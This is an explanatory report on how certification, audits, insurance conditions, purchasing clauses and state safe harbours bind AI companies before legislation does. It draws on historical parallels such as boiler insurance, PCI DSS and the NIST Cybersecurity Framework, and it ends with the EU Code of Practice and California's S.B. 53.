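# How safety certification, audits and purchasing rules come to bind AI companies before legislation does

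## How can a rule bind a company if no legislature passed it?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States face many safety requirements that no statute (a law passed by a legislature) imposes. A bank will not buy an AI product until it has seen the seller's security certificate. An insurer will cover the seller only if the seller keeps certain controls in place. A government office asks to test a new model before its public release. A company can usually refuse these demands without breaking any law, but it may then lose the customer, the insurance, or the goodwill of officials who can make trouble for it in other ways. A requirement is de facto mandatory when no statute imposes it but the consequences of refusal are so serious that nearly every company in that position complies.

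As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of unreleased models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the more demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 but applies in stages. Amendments in 2026 delayed its requirements for high-risk systems to December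 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product (*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, 2026).

### Soft law, standards and certificates

Lawyers call voluntary frameworks, pledges and codes of conduct "soft law". *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines it as programmes that set substantive expectations but "are not directly enforceable by governments". Soft law is attractive for AI mostly because it is fast. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* points out that regulations take a long time to write, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. Hard law is backed by courts and penalties. Executive orders fall somewhere in between. They can direct federal agencies, but, as Liu (2026) observes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a president can cancel them with a signature.

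The word "directly" matters in that definition because a government that cannot fine a company for ignoring a framework can still decline to buy from it. A private customer can also copy the framework into a contract, and a court will then enforce it like any other contractual promise.

Much soft law takes the form of standards. A standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a water pipe to show the difference between performance and design standards. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge. Management-system standards cover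 how an organisation runs itself, and include ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard.

A standard is only text until someone checks a product or company against it, and the terms for these checks are easy to confuse. A test measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. In AI, a test is usually called an evaluation. For example, testers might run a model through a thousand hacking tasks and get a score. That score alone doesn't establish whether the model is safe enough to sell. In an audit, the auditor goes further by gathering evidence and judging how far the company meets requirements set in advance.

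The official vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) does not require an audit to be independent. It treats a company's internal audit as "first-party" work, the company's own, even when a consultant runs it on the company's behalf and under its control. AI policy needs a stricter sense. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), defines an audit as a rigorous check by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an audit can include both evaluation of how a system behaves and verification, which the paper defines as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training.

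ISO/IEC calls a company's own public statement that it meets a standard a declaration, and an independent body's statement a certification. Neither carries a legal guarantee of its own, and each covers only its stated scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose cord meets an electrical safety standard that does not cover the heating element. Similarly, an AI company can hold a valid certificate for its information security even though no outside body has examined what its model will do.

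An accreditation body confirms that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Accreditation is the top level of oversight, so accreditation bodies vouch for their own compliance with the relevant standard, according to Carnahan and Phelps, though in some systems their peers assess them too. Frontier AI still lacked this level at the start of 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme for its auditors.

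### When is a voluntary rule voluntary in name only?

Trade lawyers have long had to distinguish mandatory rules from voluntary ones. WTO (2017) explains that a product that fails a "technical regulation" cannot go on sale, whereas one that fails a "standard" can, although it may lose market share if buyers prefer products that conform. The distinction was harder to apply in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna. Companies could sell tuna in the United States without a "dolphin-safe" label, but could call it dolphin-safe only if it met the American terms. Mexico argued that compliance was mandatory, and won the point. Davies (2014), in *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement*, recounts that one panellist dissented and classed the scheme as voluntary.

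For practical purposes, a rule binds an AI company if a sensible company in its position could not refuse it. Three tests help to decide this. Refusing must seriously harm the company. The company must have no practical way around the rule, such as selling to another buyer that doesn't require compliance or falling outside the rule's definitions. Someone must also check compliance, because otherwise the company could sign and carry on as before.

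NIST's Cybersecurity Framework passes all three, at least for federal agencies. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and a statute that year kept it voluntary. Liu describes what happened next. In 2016 officials reorganized the yearly audit of each agency's security around the framework's five functions, before agencies were required to use it. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it. An agency that did badly risked having its technology budget flagged or cut, and it had no other source of funds. The agency's head was personally answerable for the failure.

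According to Liu, purchasing rules then extended the framework to government contractors. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states also gave companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security matches a recognised framework. The framework remains optional for privately owned critical infrastructure as a whole, so the same document can be compulsory for an agency and voluntary for a power company. Liu gives no adoption figures, so it is harder to judge how strongly the framework affects private firms than how it reaches them.

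The White House's accord with AI companies is a borderline case. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding", but on December 3, 2026 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals. One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

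A nonbinding accord has no legal penalty, but refusing to comply could still harm a company. Hashim and colleagues remark that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If that is right, the officials who would notice a missing auditor also have a say in whether the company can release its next model. They can easily check whether a company has an auditor on December 31, but the company could hire a lenient one and show it very little. Hiring an auditor therefore looks close to compulsory for these six companies, but submitting to a thorough audit does not, at least not yet.

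The White House's earlier attempt at pledges, in 2023, fails the tests. Companies made eight commitments, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

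A zero here means that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, they have good reasons to keep security arrangements quiet, and some of them hardly train models at all. The scores may well understate what companies did in private. But the White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The first version also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so companies had promised nothing about weaker ones. Even the good scores are hard to attribute to the commitments, because nobody can tell what the companies would have done without them.

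Liu's example of failure is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration published in 2012 and hoped to turn into law. No one in Congress sponsored the 2015 draft bill. Cybersecurity had gone differently because the executive branch controlled the agencies' budgets and the contractors' contracts. It lacked that control over privacy because, as Liu puts it, "The government isn't Facebook's customer", though it is often a customer of AI companies.

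### Five routes to one small company

A rule that no legislature passed can bind a company through five routes: a buyer's contract, an insurer's condition, a court's standard of care, a technical standard needed to sell, and a government official's discretion. Ostrey, an imaginary company with forty employees, will encounter all five. It sells an AI agent, software that reads incoming paperwork, looks things up in the customer's systems and acts on what it finds. Ostrey rents its model from a frontier developer instead of training its own. It is trying to win a bank, a hospital and a federal agency as customers.

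The agency's contract leaves the least room to bargain. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, drafted a clause on AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) states that the contracting officer "must insert" the terms in contracts for AI capabilities, so the officer has no discretion to leave them out. Industry objected, and GSA put out a revision for comment in June. A law firm's alert, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), describes the revision as a set of duties for prime contractors that provide or use large language models. Another firm, PilieroMazza, adds that it applies only where such a model processes government data, but that its duties are more detailed than before. It would cover Ostrey's agent, which reads government paperwork all day.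 Public funders can set conditions too. In Japan, official AI guidelines can work as "de facto conditions for accessing public support", according to Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI Governance Really Soft*.

The bank wants proof of insurance, so Ostrey must also satisfy an insurer. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers now exclude AI-related harms from their cover altogether. Suppose Ostrey's insurer will drop this exclusion if it sees test results and a human sign-off on large payments. Ostrey could refuse, but then it would have no policy the bank will accept. The bank's purchasing form also lists ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, as a requirement that the bank won't negotiate. If most banks use the same form, meeting the standard becomes a condition of entering the market.

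The hospital is worried about a lawsuit. If the agent misfiles an allergy and a patient is harmed, a court will ask whether Ostrey and the hospital met the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. Falling short of it is negligence. That standard is unsettled for advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent audit lets a buyer show reasonable care in advance instead of having to argue about it after the harm. The hospital's lawyers can reason the same way, and they ask for the audit years before any judge does.

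Official discretion is the route Ostrey can control least. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to CSIS. If Ostrey had built its agent on Fable, a Canadian engineer on its staff would have lost access to the company's own product, and none of its certificates would have helped.

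The table lists what the three customers want to see. The bank's and hospital's lists are invented, but modeled on ordinary supplier checks. The agency's first two entries depend on GSA adopting its June clause.

| Customer | Document | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | ISO 27001 certificate | The purchasing department turns the application away |
| Bank | Proof of insurance without an AI exclusion | The bank asks Ostrey to carry the losses itself, or drops the deal |
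| Bank | Evaluation results on the bank's own kind of paperwork | The agent stays in a trial, away from live accounts |
| Hospital | Privacy contract covering patient records | The hospital may not lawfully hand the records over |
| Hospital | Audit report, and a red-team report on what testers found when they tried to make the agent cause harm | The lawyers confine the agent to billing, or refuse it |
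| Agency | Signed acceptance of the AI clause | Another bidder gets the contract |
| Agency | Record of which language model handles government data | The officer cannot confirm that Ostrey meets the clause, and the award waits |
| Agency | Security authorisation signed by an agency official | The agent cannot connect to the agency's systems |

Unlike the other requirements, the hospital's privacy contract is required by law, under rules stemming from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Ostrey's sales staff would hardly notice the difference, because they lose the hospital without the contract just as they lose the bank without the ISO certificate. But Ostrey can try a less demanding bank, as long as one exists, whereas every American hospital covered by the privacy rules needs the contract.

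Several of these documents also require information about the model underneath Ostrey's agent, which Ostrey does not control. Ostrey can test its own agent, but it cannot say how the developer trained the model or who could steal it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model it builds on. So Ostrey forwards the bank's questions to the developer. The developer can ignore a firm of forty people, but it gets the same questions from its other business customers, including some banks.

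## How did earlier technologies get binding safety rules before statutes?

In the late 1860s, a factory owner who wanted to insure a steam boiler was in much the same position as Ostrey. No law required insurance, but the insurer would not sell a policy until its inspector had examined the boiler and the owner had repaired it. Shipowners, shopkeepers and nuclear utilities have faced similar demands from someone other than a legislature. In other industries, voluntary rules changed little.

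### Steam boilers

During the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re. Many factory owners treated the loss of a boiler and one or two workers as a normal part of doing business. In 1865, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, and over 1,800 people died. A year later, businessmen in Connecticut responded to the problem of boiler explosions by founding the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which Munich Re now owns.

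Hartford inspected boilers before insuring them. It paid when an insured boiler burst, so it had good reason to inspect carefully. In a company report printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* in 1869, it claimed that it had accepted only boilers in good repair and had 2,500 in its care. By the start of 1888, its inspectors had examined 799,582 boilers, presumably counting repeat visits, and found 522,873 defects, according to *Steam*, an engineering handbook. Hartford also wrote construction standards, which Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates to 1888. The boiler manufacturers' association adopted them the next year.

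None of this bound owners who were willing to go uninsured, and state law did little to constrain them either. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, also from 1869, said that most states seemed to have some kind of supervision on their books but that it was nearly worthless. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts then wrote the first state boiler code, and Ohio and Michigan followed, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

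Manufacturers now had a new problem because each state wanted its own design rules and stamp. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a single code, and published 114 small pages of rules in 1915. An insurance engineer sat on the committee alongside professors, boiler manufacturers and a steel producer.

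Some of the industry fought the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes manufacturers who objected to limits on pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer who accused ASME of underhand dealing. Californian manufacturers feared that eastern rivals would take their market. According to the California department, the state's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the previous ten, and built them 30% more cheaply. All but one of the 50 states eventually wrote parts of the code into law.

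Congress regulated steamboat boilers in 1838 and again in 1852, before Hartford existed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with river traffic, and finds that the 1852 law brought a sharp initial drop in explosions, while the 1838 law did not. But boilers became steadily safer per person-mile throughout, and the study suggests that federal research on boilers may have helped more than federal rules. On land, too, engineers were learning to build better boilers, so neither Hartford nor the state codes should be credited with the whole improvement there.

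### Electrical goods and ships

Fire insurers brought safety rules to electricity in roughly the way Hartford had brought them to steam. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year, with insurers' backing, he opened a small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL wrote standards, tested products against them and sent inspectors to the factories that used its label. The insurers had no contracts with lamp manufacturers, but they insured the buildings where the lamps were used. An owner with unapproved equipment could expect a higher premium or no policy, so builders and shops asked for labelled goods.

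Statutes came piecemeal. Insurers helped to draft the National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities and states later wrote it into their building laws. Federal workplace rules now generally require employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. No federal statute requires the UL mark on a household toaster, but a manufacturer will struggle to get a large American store to stock a toaster without a recognised safety mark.

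Marine insurance had worked this way since the eighteenth century. London underwriters usually could not inspect the ships they insured, so in 1760 customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to publish a register that graded each ship's hull and equipment, based on surveyors' inspections. A poor grade made a ship expensive to insure and hard to hire out. Shipowners disliked the grading so much that they launched their own register in 1799. The two competed until 1834, when they merged as Lloyd's Register and shipowners got seats on the governing committee.

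Lloyd's Register and its foreign counterparts, called classification societies, later wrote detailed construction rules. In 1890 Parliament limited how deeply owners could load British ships, using tables that Lloyd's Register had helped draw up. The main international treaty on ship safety now requires ships to meet the rules of a recognised classification society or equivalent national standards. Many governments also delegate their official ship surveys to the societies.

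### Payment cards

The card companies built their system much faster. Thieves were stealing card numbers from shops' computers, and the banks that had issued the cards bore most of the cost of the fraud. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and the other large networks merged their security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS).

A shop that takes cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has one with the card network. If the shop leaks card numbers, the network can fine the bank, and the bank can recover the fine from the shop. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards. It can't switch to a network with looser rules, because the main ones all use the same standard. Inspection is the weak part. The largest merchants have to bring in an approved assessor every year, but most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

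States later wrote the standard into law. Since January 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey of state security laws. In exchange, a business that complies owes no damages for a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted on purpose. The statute is unusual in referring to the current version, which means the legal duty changes whenever the card companies revise their standard, without a vote in the legislature. Ohio was more cautious and protects a company that complies with PCI DSS only if it also follows a broader security framework, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. Iowa has the same condition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

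### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants already needed a federal licence when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police higher standards for itself. By the end of the year, utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to evaluate each plant about every two years, and it keeps the results confidential.

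Every nuclear plant operator joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and can charge more after a poor evaluation. INPO could also turn to the regulator. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also pointed out that INPO had few companies to watch and that regulation limited competition between them. No statute has adopted INPO's evaluations as law, and the commission's backing may have made one unnecessary.

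### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In 2011 and 2012 Congress considered several bills on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, but passed none. The Congressional Research Service describes President Obama's executive order of February 2013 as an attempt to deal with the problem without legislation. The order, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), gave NIST 240 days to publish a draft framework and a year to finish it, and required the agency to draw on existing industry standards as far as possible. Hundreds of organisations contributed, and NIST published the first version in February 2014.

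The order gave agencies no new power to regulate, but it did have officials look for other ways to persuade companies. Three departments had to propose incentives for taking part, and the Defense Department and GSA had 120 days to advise on putting security standards into federal purchasing. So a year before the framework existed, the White House already had in mind the spread through contracts that Liu describes.

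The 2016 audit reform applied the framework's five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to two sets of questions. DHS's *FY 2016 CIO FISMA Metrics* covered what agencies reported about themselves, and its *FY 2016 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* covered what their inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, had to check. The Securities and Exchange Commission's inspector general, for example, graded the agency at level 2 or 3 on each function, below level 4, which counted as effective.

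Security seemed to improve that year. Federal News Network's *Post-OPM hack efforts to close cyber gaps paid off in 2016* reports that the number of large civilian agencies meeting the government's security goals rose from 5 to 13 out of 23. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) credited its own oversight, but it was partly evaluating its own work, and the recent theft of millions of federal personnel records had given every agency another reason to act quickly.

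The obligation became explicit in May 2017, when the White House's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure* (2017) stated that each agency head "shall use" the framework. An OMB memo then gave agencies until May 26 to name a responsible official and until July 14 to file an action plan. OMB would grade each agency as "high risk", "at risk" or "managing risk". By August 9, the agency's head, or a senior official the head had chosen, had to sign a reply explaining what the agency would do about the remaining risks.

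Liu attributes all this to the threat to agencies' technology budgets. The memo required agencies to prepare their budget material in line with the framework, but its instructions contain no threat of cuts. The president's order called for a plan to meet urgent unmet budget needs, which might mean more money for a weak agency. Liu could well be right about the pressure, since an agency that needs OMB's support for its budget every year may not need a written threat. But the argument rests on OMB's position in the budget process, and Liu names no agency that lost funds.

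A binding framework also did not guarantee that agencies were secure. OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018) assessed 96 agencies across 76 metrics and placed 71 of the agencies in the two worst grades, so the government at least knew how widespread the problem was.

The state laws that name the framework have a separate origin. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces them to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. State attorneys general investigated for five years, and throughout the settlement talks nobody could say what "reasonable security" meant. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, consulted a group of private-sector experts, who concluded that frightening businesses had not worked and proposed rewarding them instead.

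Under the resulting 2018 law, a company that faces a negligence suit or similar claim over a data breach has a defence if it kept and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. NIST's is on the list, and so is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Other states have varied the reward:

- Utah's defence also covers claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify the victims, but a company loses it if it knew of the threat and did not act in reasonable time.
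- Connecticut protects companies only against punitive damages.
- Texas offers similar protection to firms with fewer than 250 employees. The smallest firms have simplified requirements, and the NIST framework comes in at 100 employees, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*.

Liu's description of these laws as hardening the framework is only partly true. An Ohio company that ignores the framework breaks no law; it gives up the safe harbour and faces the same lawsuit it would have faced in 2017. Crowell & Moring suggests that the listed frameworks may influence what courts and regulators treat as the minimum. If they do, ignoring the framework will become riskier, even in cases where nobody has invoked the safe harbour.

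### Two codes without a penalty

The same White House issued the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in the same period as the framework. It set out seven consumer rights over the data companies collected. Companies and privacy advocates were supposed to negotiate codes of conduct based on these rights, but no company had to sign one. The administration's 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the principles. Liu recounts that industry said the bill would slow innovation, while advocacy groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Because both sides opposed it, the bill never found a sponsor. No insurer or payment network had adopted the principles in the meantime, so they had no private enforcement either.

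Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, got much further. King and Lenox start their account with the industry's reputation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies, so one careless firm hurt the reputation of them all. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning.

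The codes required companies to have programmes and staff, but each company chose its own targets. A company could meet the duty to cut waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for poor performance. King and Lenox explain that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other. AI companies trying to discipline one another would face the same difficulty.

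To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the toxic releases that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of size *s*:

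E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A plant whose actual emissions exceeded E* was dirty for its size and line of business. King and Lenox averaged the gap between actual emissions and E* across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year. They allowed for each firm's size, public visibility, focus on chemicals and initial dirtiness.

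Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members kept improving at about their old pace while other firms sped up. A stricter test, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members. Few firms joined or left during those years, which limited what the test could detect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions, but much weaker reason to think it made them worse. It did not measure accidents, which a programme created after Bhopal might have been expected to prevent.

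King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. The association was already moving towards outside verification when they wrote. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later cited a federal report that partly credited the research with improving the programme.

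### Does the government have to hold the purse?

Liu's explanation, which the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026, rests on the government's control of budgets and contracts. It fits the two cases Liu compares, but those cases also differ in other ways. The privacy bill threatened a profitable business in personal data, whereas the security framework let companies choose how much of it to use.

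Boilers are harder to fit into Liu's account. No government funded the Brockton shoe factory, and Hartford's customers accepted inspection because they wanted insurance. When Massachusetts regulated boilers, it used a state's ordinary power to forbid dangerous equipment. Payment cards are harder still to fit, because the government was not a party to the contracts. PCI DSS was already compulsory for shops when Nevada wrote it into statute, about five years after the card companies' first version. Even Liu's own success story, Ohio's safe harbour, covers private businesses that may never have received money from the state, and it came out of frustration over a data breach.

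A broader version of the explanation fits the cases better. Rules took hold where someone could withhold something a company needed and had a reason to care whether the company complied. Hartford paid for explosions and the banks paid for fraud. OMB paid for neither, but it had the president's order behind it and controlled a process that no agency could avoid. The chemical association, by contrast, depended on its members for dues. This version still rests on famous cases, though, and insurers may well have written other standards that everyone ignored and historians forgot.

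Dependence also does not explain why legislatures eventually act. A disaster led states to start adopting boiler codes, but manufacturers tired of conflicting rules helped spread a single code. AI companies facing different laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar reason to want one national standard, though they may prefer a weaker one.

| Case | Harm | Who wrote the standard | Cost of refusing | Who inspected | Statute |
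|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | Explosions | Hartford, then ASME | No insurance; later, no legal sale or use | Insurer's and state inspectors | State codes after 1905; 49 states adopted parts of ASME's code |
| Electrical goods | Fires and shocks | UL and insurers' committees | Dearer insurance for buildings; lost sales | UL | Local building codes and federal workplace rules |
| Ships | Sinkings | Classification societies | Dearer insurance; fewer cargoes | Societies' surveyors | Load-line law in 1890; later a treaty |
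| Payment cards | Card fraud | Card networks | Fines; loss of card payments | Approved assessors, or the shop itself | Nevada from 2010; partial credit in Ohio and Iowa |
| Nuclear plants | Reactor accidents | INPO | Dearer insurance; trouble with the regulator | INPO's peer teams | Licensing law came first; none adopted INPO's evaluations |
| NIST framework, federal agencies | Hacking | NIST with industry | Bad grades; possible budget trouble | Inspectors general and OMB | None requiring the framework itself; an executive order in 2017 |
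| NIST framework, private firms | Hacking | NIST with industry | Loss of a legal defence in some states | Nobody routinely | State safe harbours from 2018 |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | Misuse of personal data | White House | Almost nothing | Nobody | Draft bill in 2015 found no sponsor |
| Responsible Care, to the late 1990s | Pollution and accidents | Chemical industry association | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | The companies themselves | None adopting the codes |

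## How did companies' own safety promises become obligations?

AI companies' first safety promises were much like Responsible Care. The companies chose their own targets, and nobody outside could punish them for falling short. Between 2025 and 2027, laws in Europe, California and New York attached legal consequences to such promises, in most cases without requiring the leading companies to promise much more than they already had.

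### Pledges and frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The September signatories accepted a broader version, which covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best, even if a competitor already had a stronger one.

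Wang and colleagues scored these promises using 30 indicators, two to seven for each commitment, with wording taken directly from the commitments. They accepted only documents that the company had published as evidence, so leaks and newspaper reports did not count. Some indicators were easy to judge, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws, but others, such as whether it "empowers" its trust and safety teams, remained partly a matter of opinion.

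OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher, but these were mostly the same companies, so the study cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of membership.

The 17% average for protecting model weights measures whether companies had shown that they secure the weights against hackers, watch for insider threats and limit which staff have access. If these three criteria counted equally, the five companies that scored above zero (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about 8 of a possible 15 points between them. Meta scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less reason to guard them.

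The White House commitments did not specify what a company should do if a test found something alarming. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, tried to do so. These were the first safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks use if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model. The company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

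At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more signed later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published frameworks after the summit. By that count, eight signatories did not, and they faced no penalty. But lawmakers now had a dozen public documents containing thresholds and procedures, and a law could refer to such documents instead of spelling out the procedures itself. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.

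### Europe's optional code

The EU took a different approach because its AI Act already contained duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice*, published in final form on July 10, 2025, to clarify this.

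Signing the code is optional. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, while one that doesn't must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be found in breach. Signing mainly makes enforcement more predictable, because the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code.

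OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta has kept offering AI products in Europe, so signing is hardly mandatory in practice. The duties behind the code are legally binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose those fines in August 2026.

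The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. When a company changes the framework, it must record how and why. But if the new version is too weak to control the risks, the company may be in breach of the Act even if it follows that version fully.

### Breaking your own rules in California

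California first tried a tougher bill, S.B. 1047. It would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

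S.B. 53 applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Ostrey, which rents its model, falls well outside this definition. The main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, and the penalty is in section 22757.15.

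| Clause | What a large developer must do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers ten topics | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| 22757.12(b) | Review the framework every year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Whether to make the framework stricter or looser |
| 22757.12(c) | Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators | Whether to use outside evaluators |
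| 22757.12(d) | Send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using its models internally | The timetable, if it is reasonable |
| 22757.12(e) | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework | Little, though the clause excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
| 22757.12(f) | Describe and justify any redactions, and keep the full text for five years | What to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety |
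| 22757.15 | Pay up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to comply with its own framework | Nothing |

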